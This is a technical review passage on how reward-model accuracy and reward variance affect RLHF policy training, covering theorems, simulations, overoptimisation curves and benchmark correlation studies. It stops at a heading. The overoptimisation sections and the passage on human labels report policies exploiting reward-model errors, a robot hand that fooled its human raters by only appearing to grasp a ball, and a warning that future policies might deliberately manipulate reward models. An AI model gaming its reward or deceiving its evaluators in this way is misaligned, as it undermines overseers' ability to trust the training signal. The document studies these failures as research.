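To find out whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy, researchers need to know the true quality of thousands of outputs at many points in training. Paying people to judge them all is expensive, so many studies use one reward model as a substitute for human preference. This model labels the pairs used to train other reward models, and later grades the policies trained with those models. Its scores are defined as the true quality, so the researchers can check at any point how much a policy has improved. In mathematical proofs, researchers can assume a true reward without computing it.

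Razin and colleagues used theory and simulation to study what makes a reward model raise the true reward quickly when a policy trains on its scores. They concluded that the model must not only rank answers correctly but also give scores that differ enough between the answers the policy is likely to write.

### Accuracy and reward variance

Let $r_G$ be the true reward and $r$ the reward model's score. For a prompt $x$ and some source $D$ of answer pairs, accuracy is the probability that the two put a pair in the same order:

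$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \Pr_{\{y,y'\} \sim D}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y'))\big].$$

This is label accuracy on a benchmark of answer pairs labeled by the true reward. The result depends on whether the pairs in $D$ are off-policy, as in an existing dataset, or on-policy.

Reward variance measures how far apart the scores lie on answers $y$ drawn from the policy $\pi$:

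$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)])^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

In the second form, reward variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. It therefore depends on the size of the gaps, while accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Variance also depends on the policy, because an answer that the policy almost never writes hardly affects the average.

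Suppose a policy writes two answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49. The mean is 0.5 and each score is 0.01 from it, so the variance is 0.0001. Another reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, for a variance of 0.16. Both models rank the same answer first, so they have the same accuracy.

These two variances are comparable only if the models use the same scale. Multiplying the first model's scores by 40 would widen its gap to 0.8 and raise its variance to 0.16 without adding any information. Razin and colleagues therefore put all scores on a common scale before comparing models. They sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts, then subtracted each reward model's mean over the 5,000 answers and divided by its standard deviation. The total variance is then 1, and the reward variance is roughly the share of it between answers to the same prompt. The rest is variance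 between prompts, which can't help the policy because it doesn't choose its prompts. A model with low reward variance therefore gives scores that vary mostly with the prompt and little among answers to the same prompt.

### Why low variance slows training

RLHF usually uses policy-gradient algorithms, which raise or lower an answer's probability more the further its score is from the average. If all the likely answers score about the same, the policy hardly changes.

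The first theorem turns this into a minimum training time. Let $V$ be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time $t$ until the expected reward has risen by a chosen amount satisfies

$$t \ge C \cdot V^{-1/3}.$$

The theorem holds for both the reward model's own score and the true reward. The factor $C$ depends on the size of the rise, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. In the example, the variance under the second reward model is 1,600 times the variance under the first. The cube root of 1,600 is 11.7, so with the same $C$ the minimum time is about twelve times as long under the first reward model as under the second.

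Earlier work had shown that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each training update, shrinks with the variance. That alone doesn't prove that training will be slow, since a gradient can start small and grow quickly. Razin and colleagues showed that when the variance is low, the higher-order derivatives are also small, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly.

The theorem sets only a lower limit, so it does not guarantee that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025), which concerns models that reason about images as well as text, proves a partial converse for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm: the expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. This improvement is in the score used for training, so a reward model whose scores are widely spread but wrong can quickly make a policy worse.

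### Perfect rankings and slow teachers

The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, the true reward rises arbitrarily slowly under some perfectly accurate reward model and fast under some almost completely inaccurate one.

The proof constructs a perfectly accurate reward model and an inaccurate one. The accurate model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, so the variance is close to zero. The inaccurate model gives the top score to one excellent answer and low, nearly equal scores to the rest, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers there are 499,500 pairs, and this model can be right only on the 999 that include the excellent answer, an accuracy of at most 0.2%. But training on its scores moves the policy strongly toward that answer. The time this takes is at most roughly proportional to one over the answer's initial probability, so the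 policy must already be able to write it occasionally.

A more general version of the result covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, including two high ones. Razin and colleagues stress that this does not mean accurate reward models are bad for training. At nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others work badly, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which kind a given model is.

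According to the third theorem, which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy. Suppose A and B are both excellent answers. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for B. If a policy writes the favoured answer with probability $p$, the reward variance is $4p(1-p)$. For a policy that writes A half the time and B once in a thousand answers, the variance is 1 under the first reward model and 0.004 under the second, so it learns faster from the first. A policy with these probabilities swapped learns faster from the second. In the proof, both groups of policies start with the same true reward, so initial quality doesn't explain the difference. A single ranking of reward models therefore can't be right for both groups.

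The proofs simplify training by treating it as a continuous process with infinitely small steps and by assuming exact gradients, whereas a real run estimates each gradient from a few sampled answers. The second and third theorems also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every prompt. Such a policy can't generalise, so training it to favour one answer doesn't teach it to favour a paraphrase. The first theorem applies to ordinary language models, but the network's sensitivity to its weights could in principle grow during training and offset the low variance.

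For best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the answer it ranks first among the N is the best one. The model that scores 0.51 and 0.49 is just as useful as the one that scores 0.9 and 0.1. This guarantee doesn't hold for imperfect reward models. Two models might both rank 80% of pairs correctly, but one might confuse good answers with slightly better ones while the other occasionally ranks a terrible answer first.

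### Testing the theory against ArmoRM

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the ground truth. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they first trained on examples of good answers. They used ArmoRM to relabel UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs, ranging from all from the policy to all from UltraFeedback. They made a sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores for half the training prompts by 0.001, which preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt but leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from on those prompts.

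| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy on each reward model's scores with RLOO, a policy-gradient algorithm. For each prompt, RLOO sampled two answers and rewarded each by its score minus the other's, so the training signal was the kind of gap that reward variance measures.

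After one epoch, which covers half the prompts in the software used, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in true reward, compared with −0.51 for off-policy accuracy and −0.28 for on-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. This fits the theory, in which variance determines how fast the policy moves and accuracy determines how much of that movement is in the right direction.

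The correlations are computed from only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly influences them. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together from the first row of the table to the fifth, so their rankings can't show which of the two matters. Only the sixth model, with perfect accuracy and very low variance, separates them, and nobody would build such a model for use. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to pass the usual 5% significance test, so the 0.83 only just passes and the −0.51 does not.

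Repeating the experiment with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, gave weaker results for variance:

| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently in training | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, another reward model as the truth | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
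| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback answers | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

All five correlations between variance and true improvement are positive, but the headline figure is by far the highest. In the last setting, even the combined measure predicts little, which Razin and colleagues attribute to the nearly equal variances of the five trained reward models there. The combined measure is the more dependable finding, and accuracy plays a substantial role in it.

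In the first couple of epochs, some of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM did, even though ArmoRM defined the true reward. ArmoRM's variance is low, at 0.256, so it gave the policy a weaker training signal. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and in some cases fell. This was especially common with reward models that had high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy. Accurate reward models also achieved a given true reward with less KL divergence from the original policy. The longer a developer plans to train, the more reason they have to prioritize accuracy over variance.

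Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that multiplying all scores by a large number did not change the pattern. When likely answers score almost the same, random error dominates the estimated gradient, and scaling enlarges the error along with the signal. They suggest, as a possible alternative, training reward models to leave wider margins between the scores of different answers.

### One reward model, several policies

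For the third theorem, the team trained six policies with each of four public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The columns below are ordered from highest to lowest RewardBench score, and each entry is the increase in true reward.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
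| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three 1B policies did best with a different reward model, as the theorem allows. The three larger policies all did best with the reward model that leads on RewardBench, though for the last of them the differences are within the variation between runs. The table therefore supports a modest version of the claim, that the best reward model can change with the policy, although the benchmark leader was a reasonable choice for most of these policies.

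RM-Gemma-2B shows why high reward variance is not enough for effective training. It had the highest reward variance for every policy, and policies trained on it raised its own score the most. For Pythia-1B, that score rose by 0.474, but the true reward, measured by ArmoRM, rose by only 0.108. RM-Gemma-2B's on-policy accuracy was the lowest of the four reward models, at about 64% for Pythia-1B, so much of what the policy learned did not improve the true reward.

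*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a follow-up, compared accuracy on prompts from the policy's training set with accuracy on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 accuracy was much worse at predicting which reward model would lead to the better policy, and it correlated negatively with improvement. The main pattern also held with a different set of prompts, when a Skywork reward model replaced ArmoRM as the ground truth, and when a GPT model judged the trained policies instead. So part of the weak link between accuracy and training results may come from measuring accuracy on the wrong prompts, which is easier to fix than a flaw in accuracy itself.

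### Overoptimisation curves

The late falls in true reward were expected, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured the same effect in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They also established the method of treating one reward model's scores as the true reward, and called that model the gold reward model. Theirs had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs, and optimised a policy against each of these models.

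As optimisation went on, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. Both differ between best-of-N and reinforcement learning. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the peak would be a gain of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, reached by choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would return to zero at $d = 5$, which would take more than a hundred billion samples. Best-of-N can therefore waste computation, but unlike reinforcement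 learning it would rarely go far enough to lose its whole benefit.

The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and the formula's predictions then matched an experiment with N up to 60,000.

In these experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the true reward peaked higher. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, since reward models trained on fewer barely beat chance. Using four times as much fresh data brought a substantial gain, but repeating the same data four times did not. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for their suspicion that two reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would resist optimisation equally well, whatever their size and data. Held-out loss is closely related to accuracy, so these results are among the better evidence that a reward model that predicts labels well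 is also a better target for optimisation.

A KL penalty raised the smaller reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not raise the gold score, so its effect was like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

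Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Several mechanisms can cause this, and the curves help distinguish them. In the mildest, the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent random noise, so choosing outputs with high scores partly means choosing those whose noise happens to be high. If both parts are normally distributed with equal variances, a rise of 2 in the score brings an expected rise of only 1 in true reward. True reward still never falls in this case, however hard one optimises. Because the curves show it falling, this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it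 helps.

### How much the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that only a share $p$ of those answers suits any given prompt. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed, they prove that

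$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and give no information about the rest. No method can therefore use the data to do better than find the best of the answers it covers, and the best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the average. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so moving the policy further helps only until $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$. Beyond that, moving it further without more data risks overoptimisation.

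The experiments used the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-N reached grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This explained 99% of the variation for the smallest model. Such growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. For the smallest model, growth with $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and the data could not distinguish the two. For the two larger models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better when the labels were free of noise.

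Aouad and colleagues found each peak using the true reward, which a developer can't see. They also tested only best-of-N and a reweighting of existing samples that imitates reinforcement learning, so they never updated a policy's weights. Their results are therefore better evidence of how much improvement a reward model makes possible than of how much a training run will achieve.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

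Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the policy optimised against it. They made ten reward models from the same base model by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Any one could serve as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect versions of it, which gave 90 pairings. They optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy by best-of-N and by PPO.

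The study calls its outcome measure policy regret, but it computes the share of the possible gain in true reward that the policy achieves, so higher is better. For example, if training on the true reward would raise it from 1 to 3, and training on the imperfect reward model raises it to 2.5, the policy has achieved 75% of the possible gain.

Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with this share at 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.64 under PPO. Higher accuracy therefore helped on average, though reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. The lower correlation under PPO fits the rest of the evidence, since PPO moves the policy further from the outputs on which accuracy was measured.

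The choice of answer pairs in the test also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the pairs matched very good answers against middling ones, and best-of-N results best when they matched middling answers against poor ones. A policy trained with PPO soon writes mostly good answers, so telling those apart matters more. Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly.

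Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from sampling the test answers from the policy itself, which is somewhat at odds with the findings of Razin and colleagues. Doing so raised the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. The two teams may have reached different results because they built their reward models differently. Razin and colleagues varied how much on-policy data each model had seen, which affects on-policy and off-policy accuracy differently, whereas Wen and colleagues varied only the number of reversed labels, which probably harms both alike.

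They also calculated that if the errors were purely random noise, half of any rise in the reward model's score would be real at 75% accuracy, and about nine tenths would be real at 90%. Several of their reward models deviated substantially from this relationship, so their errors must have had some structure that a policy could exploit.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied the accuracy of each reward model by stopping its training at different points. For all three qualities, the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones.

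The evidence for a general paradox is weak. The study used one dataset and one reward model design, and the separate models that judged the final policies were right only 70% to 78% of the time, about the same as the best reward models under test. If the judges had shared the faults of the most accurate reward models, they should have favoured the policies trained on them, so shared bias doesn't easily explain the result. But the judges made so many errors that small differences between policies are hard to trust. The reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality, so reward variance doesn't fully explain the result either. The study provides better evidence that the most accurate reward model can fail to produce the best policy than that moderate accuracy is a good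 target.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also found a gap between best-of-N and PPO. It used UltraRM-13b as the ground truth and compared several ways of training a reward model with 3 billion parameters. A standard Bradley-Terry model and two alternatives performed similarly under best-of-N. Under PPO, however, the policies trained on the two alternatives quickly got worse, a problem that best-of-N tests alone would not have revealed.

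### ArmoRM is not a person

If accuracy alone determined how well a reward model works for training, this would have to be true for ArmoRM's preferences as well as people's. It is not, so a simulation that uses ArmoRM's preferences as the ground truth is enough to disprove the general rule. The simulation also allows experiments that are impossible with human judges, such as building a reward model that agrees with the ground truth on every pair and then shrinking its scores. Doing this for human preferences would require a complete record of them, which nobody has.

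The size of an effect is harder to carry over to human preferences, because ArmoRM always gives the same answer the same score, while people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed about a third of their labels, and their rule still held. But random errors average out as data accumulates. If two groups of people have a lasting disagreement, more data won't remove it, and there may be no single true reward for the policy to approach.

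Simulated studies may also make reward models look safer to optimise than they are, because the simulated truth and the reward models under test are all language models trained on similar text. Wen and colleagues even built theirs from the same base and data. If both the truth and the tested model score long, confident answers highly, a policy that learns to write them will appear to improve, and the simulation will show no overoptimisation even where a human reader would see a lot of it. The choice of truth can matter even within one family. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the true reward barely fell under heavy best-of-N optimisation when the model with no reversed labels served as the truth, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the others when a model with 15% reversed labels was used instead.

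Human labels can also differ from what the labellers want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball, by placing itself where the people watching could not tell the difference. This kind of failure cannot be detected in a simulation that treats the labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their policies to manipulate a reward model deliberately, because the models of 2022 were too weak. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could do so.

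## Real reward models in use: do benchmark scores predict better outputs?

Benchmarking a reward model costs much less than a training run, so developers would like to choose one from a leaderboard. To test whether this works, several teams have used different reward models in the same way on the same policy and compared the results with the models' benchmark scores.

| Study | Reward models | Policy | Use | Outcome measure | Correlation with benchmark score |
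|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Best of 16 | Seven automatic tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | PPO | Nine automatic tests | 0.72, or −0.72 without three deliberately bad models |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | Tulu 2 13B | PPO | Six automatic tests | 0.55 |
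| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | Best of 16; PPO | A model judge | 0.26; 0.37 |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | 13 | Four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | RLOO | Another reward model's score | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Each correlation is with the team's own benchmark, except in the last row, where it is with accuracy on the policy's training prompts. The correlations range from strongly positive to negative, and much of the difference comes from how each team used the reward models.

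### Picking the best of sixteen answers

The strongest result is for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute had trained on example answers but not on preferences. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per prompt. They graded the picks with seven standard tests covering mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. A reward model's average grade correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

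The team deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. They also tried stronger ones, but those got so many of the 16 answers right that it mattered little which answer was selected. The 0.87 therefore applies to cases where selection can improve results a lot. A developer whose policy already answers most prompts correctly should expect less benefit from a better reward model.

Among the benchmark's domains, Factuality had the highest correlation with the average grade, and mathematics predicted results in mathematics and coding well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

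This can make the overall score misleading. A reward model trained only on a preference dataset from the developer Skywork scored 67.1 on RewardBench 2, while one trained on the Allen Institute's Tulu dataset scored 60.0. But the Tulu-trained model picked better answers, with an average grade of 53.6 against 50.0. The Skywork-trained model led by 34 points on Focus and 9 on Safety, but trailed by 7 on Factuality. Its advantage was mostly in skills that the seven tests hardly used.

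### PPO and the plateau

For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy by PPO with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. For comparison, the starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained by DPO on the Tulu preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
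| Tulu RL | Skywork and Tulu | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu RL | Skywork and Tulu | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
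| Tulu SFT | Tulu, reversed | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, reversed | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu SFT | Tulu, reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

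The first nine reward models come from the same line of models as the policy and were trained on prompts like those used in PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second-lowest of the nine. The lowest-scoring reward model also produced a better policy than the highest-scoring one.

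These small differences probably mean very little. The fourth and seventh reward models in the table have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of training passes, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points, two thirds of the range across all nine. The more cautious reading is that the benchmark score stopped mattering above some level in this set-up, not that a score of 55.5 is better for PPO than 68.5.

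Below that level it mattered a great deal. The three reward models trained on reversed preferences produced much worse policies, the worst of which scored 38.0. The overall correlation is positive only because of these three models. Calculated from the table, it is 0.72 for all 17 reward models, −0.72 for the 14 with ordinary training data, and −0.26 for the nine that match the policy. So the benchmark helped to identify harmful reward models, but not to rank the competent ones.

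The plateau may reflect the experiment as much as the reward models. The DPO policy also ended at about 60, so the limit may lie in the starting policy, the prompts or the nine tests. Malik and colleagues also tried various training settings and reported the best checkpoint, a saved version of the policy from partway through training. Two reward models could therefore get the same result even if one's policy collapsed after its peak and the other's did not. A developer who can't tell when to stop training might see larger differences between reward models.

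### Reward models from another lineage

The most surprising results are in the last five rows of the table. Three of these reward models had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and were the best at picking answers, but PPO training with them raised policy scores from 54.1 to only 54.5 to 56.4.

These three came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. One of them allows a fairly clean comparison because it had the same preference data, learning rate and number of training passes as two of the Tulu-based reward models. It scored 69.5 on RewardBench 2, where they scored 60.0 and 58.9, and it was slightly better at best-of-16. But the policy trained with it using PPO scored only 56.4, while theirs scored 59.5 and 60.3. Changing the base model eliminated more than half of the improvement from PPO.

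Tulu and Llama Instruct were both trained from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training, but that difference was enough to cause a large drop. They also share a tokenizer. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models with the policy's tokenizer, because others are harder to use in PPO.

The mismatch in prompts had a smaller effect. The two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork data produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5, while one trained on both Skywork and Tulu data produced a policy that scored 60.4. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so the Skywork-only models had to judge answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The Tulu data also included answers written by the starting policy, so Skywork-only training removed both the familiar prompts and the familiar answers, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

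Malik and colleagues did not establish why lineage matters. The Llama-based reward models were good at choosing between answers from the original Tulu policy, so they could evidently judge its writing at the start. They may have become less reliable as PPO changed the policy. Alternatively, low reward variance may have slowed training, but the team did not report the variance for these runs. The gap remained when the team repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

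A different benchmark would not have revealed the problem either. The three Llama-based models scored 88.6 to 89.3 on the original RewardBench, where no Tulu-based model scored above 88.3. The Llama-based models also led on the correctness half of PPE. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

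Other experiments show that a reward model from a different family than the policy can still work. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports RLHF runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with seven reward models, two of them its own. InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is from an unrelated family, raised the policy's score on the chat test AlpacaEval from 23.7 to 48.6. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is built from Llama, raised it to 50.0. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, the InternLM2 model was the only one of the other five reward models to improve the policy. Choosing a reward model from the policy's own family is therefore a sensible default for PPO, but it is not required and does not guarantee improvement.

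### Human votes after DPO

Frick and colleagues are the only team here to have asked people to judge the trained policies. They used each of nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by DPO. Llama wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and every reward model scored all 128,000. For each prompt, the chosen answer was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected answer was the one it placed at a randomly drawn rank. The team used the same ranks for every reward model, so only the scores differed.

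They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. The Arena score is a Bradley-Terry rating based on visitors' votes. The untrained policy scored 1178. The scores' 95% confidence intervals extend about 10 points either way.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
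| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |

The best policy led the untrained one by 38 points, so it would win about 55% of votes between them. Four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. One of those four had 340 billion parameters, and another was built from Llama 3.1 8B, the same family as the policy.

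Accuracy on individual human votes predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure Frick and colleagues tried, with a correlation of 0.77. (The overall accuracies in the table give 0.71.) A reward model's ability to rank whole chatbots in the right order predicted the scores hardly at all. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of PPE's 20 chatbots was closer to the voters' ranking than that of any of the other eight reward models, but it had the lowest accuracy on single votes, and the policy trained with it did not improve. DPO learns from individual pairs of answers, so errors that cancel out in a ranking of chatbots still enter the training data.

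A reward model's score in its weakest area was slightly more informative than its average score. The team put the scores for different kinds of prompt, such as mathematics, coding and easy questions, on a common scale and took each reward model's lowest. This raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. This is plausible, but such a small rise across nine models is little evidence for it by itself. Nearly all their other measures showed the same pattern, which strengthens the evidence somewhat.

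Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted the outcome less well than accuracy on human votes, as one would expect when voters decide the outcome. Among the subjects with checkable answers, mathematics was the most predictive. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. The team had picked popular models that did well on RewardBench, so their scores on it differed little.

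The 0.77 also depends heavily on two reward models. The Athene models had the highest accuracies and led to the best policies, and without them the correlation in the table falls from 0.71 to 0.28. Several people who built PPE also worked on Athene. The votes are still real, but the experiment would be more convincing if the pattern were as clear among the other seven reward models.

### Style bias and personal preferences

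Liu and colleagues tested whether a reward model that favours style over content passes that preference on to the policy. This was a real risk in 2024, when the highest-scoring reward model on RM-Bench correctly judged only 28.4% of hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% in coding.

The experiment used four reward models, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and the four Tulu 2 13B policies trained with them by PPO. It measured a policy's style bias by how much its score on an automatic chat test dropped once the test corrected for length and formatting. Reward models with higher accuracy on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons produced policies with less style bias. This is the expected direction, but four policies from four different datasets aren't enough to show that style bias in the reward model was the cause.

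Liu and colleagues also compared RM-Bench scores with the policies' results in mathematics, coding and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench. Those p-values correspond to 12 data points, as four reward models and three subjects would give. The points are not independent, because one unusually good or bad reward model affects three of them, so the evidence is weaker than p = 0.07 suggests. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for coding, on the grounds that code tends to have a uniform style. This choice gave them some freedom in how to calculate the result.

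Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison for personal preferences, using six scalar reward models from the Skywork and InternLM2 families. They used each reward model for best-of-16 and for PPO with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, then had a larger Qwen model judge whether the answers met the individual user's wishes. The rank correlation between Personalized RewardBench scores and these judgments was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

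The new benchmark did better than the older ones on every measure the team used, including those that give more weight to the top of the ranking. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The team's narrow confidence intervals account for uncertainty in each reward model's accuracy, but not for the small number of models. The test also favoured the new benchmark, because the judge used the same questions and lists of user wishes. A correlation of 0.37 is too weak to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

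### A broader test in 2026

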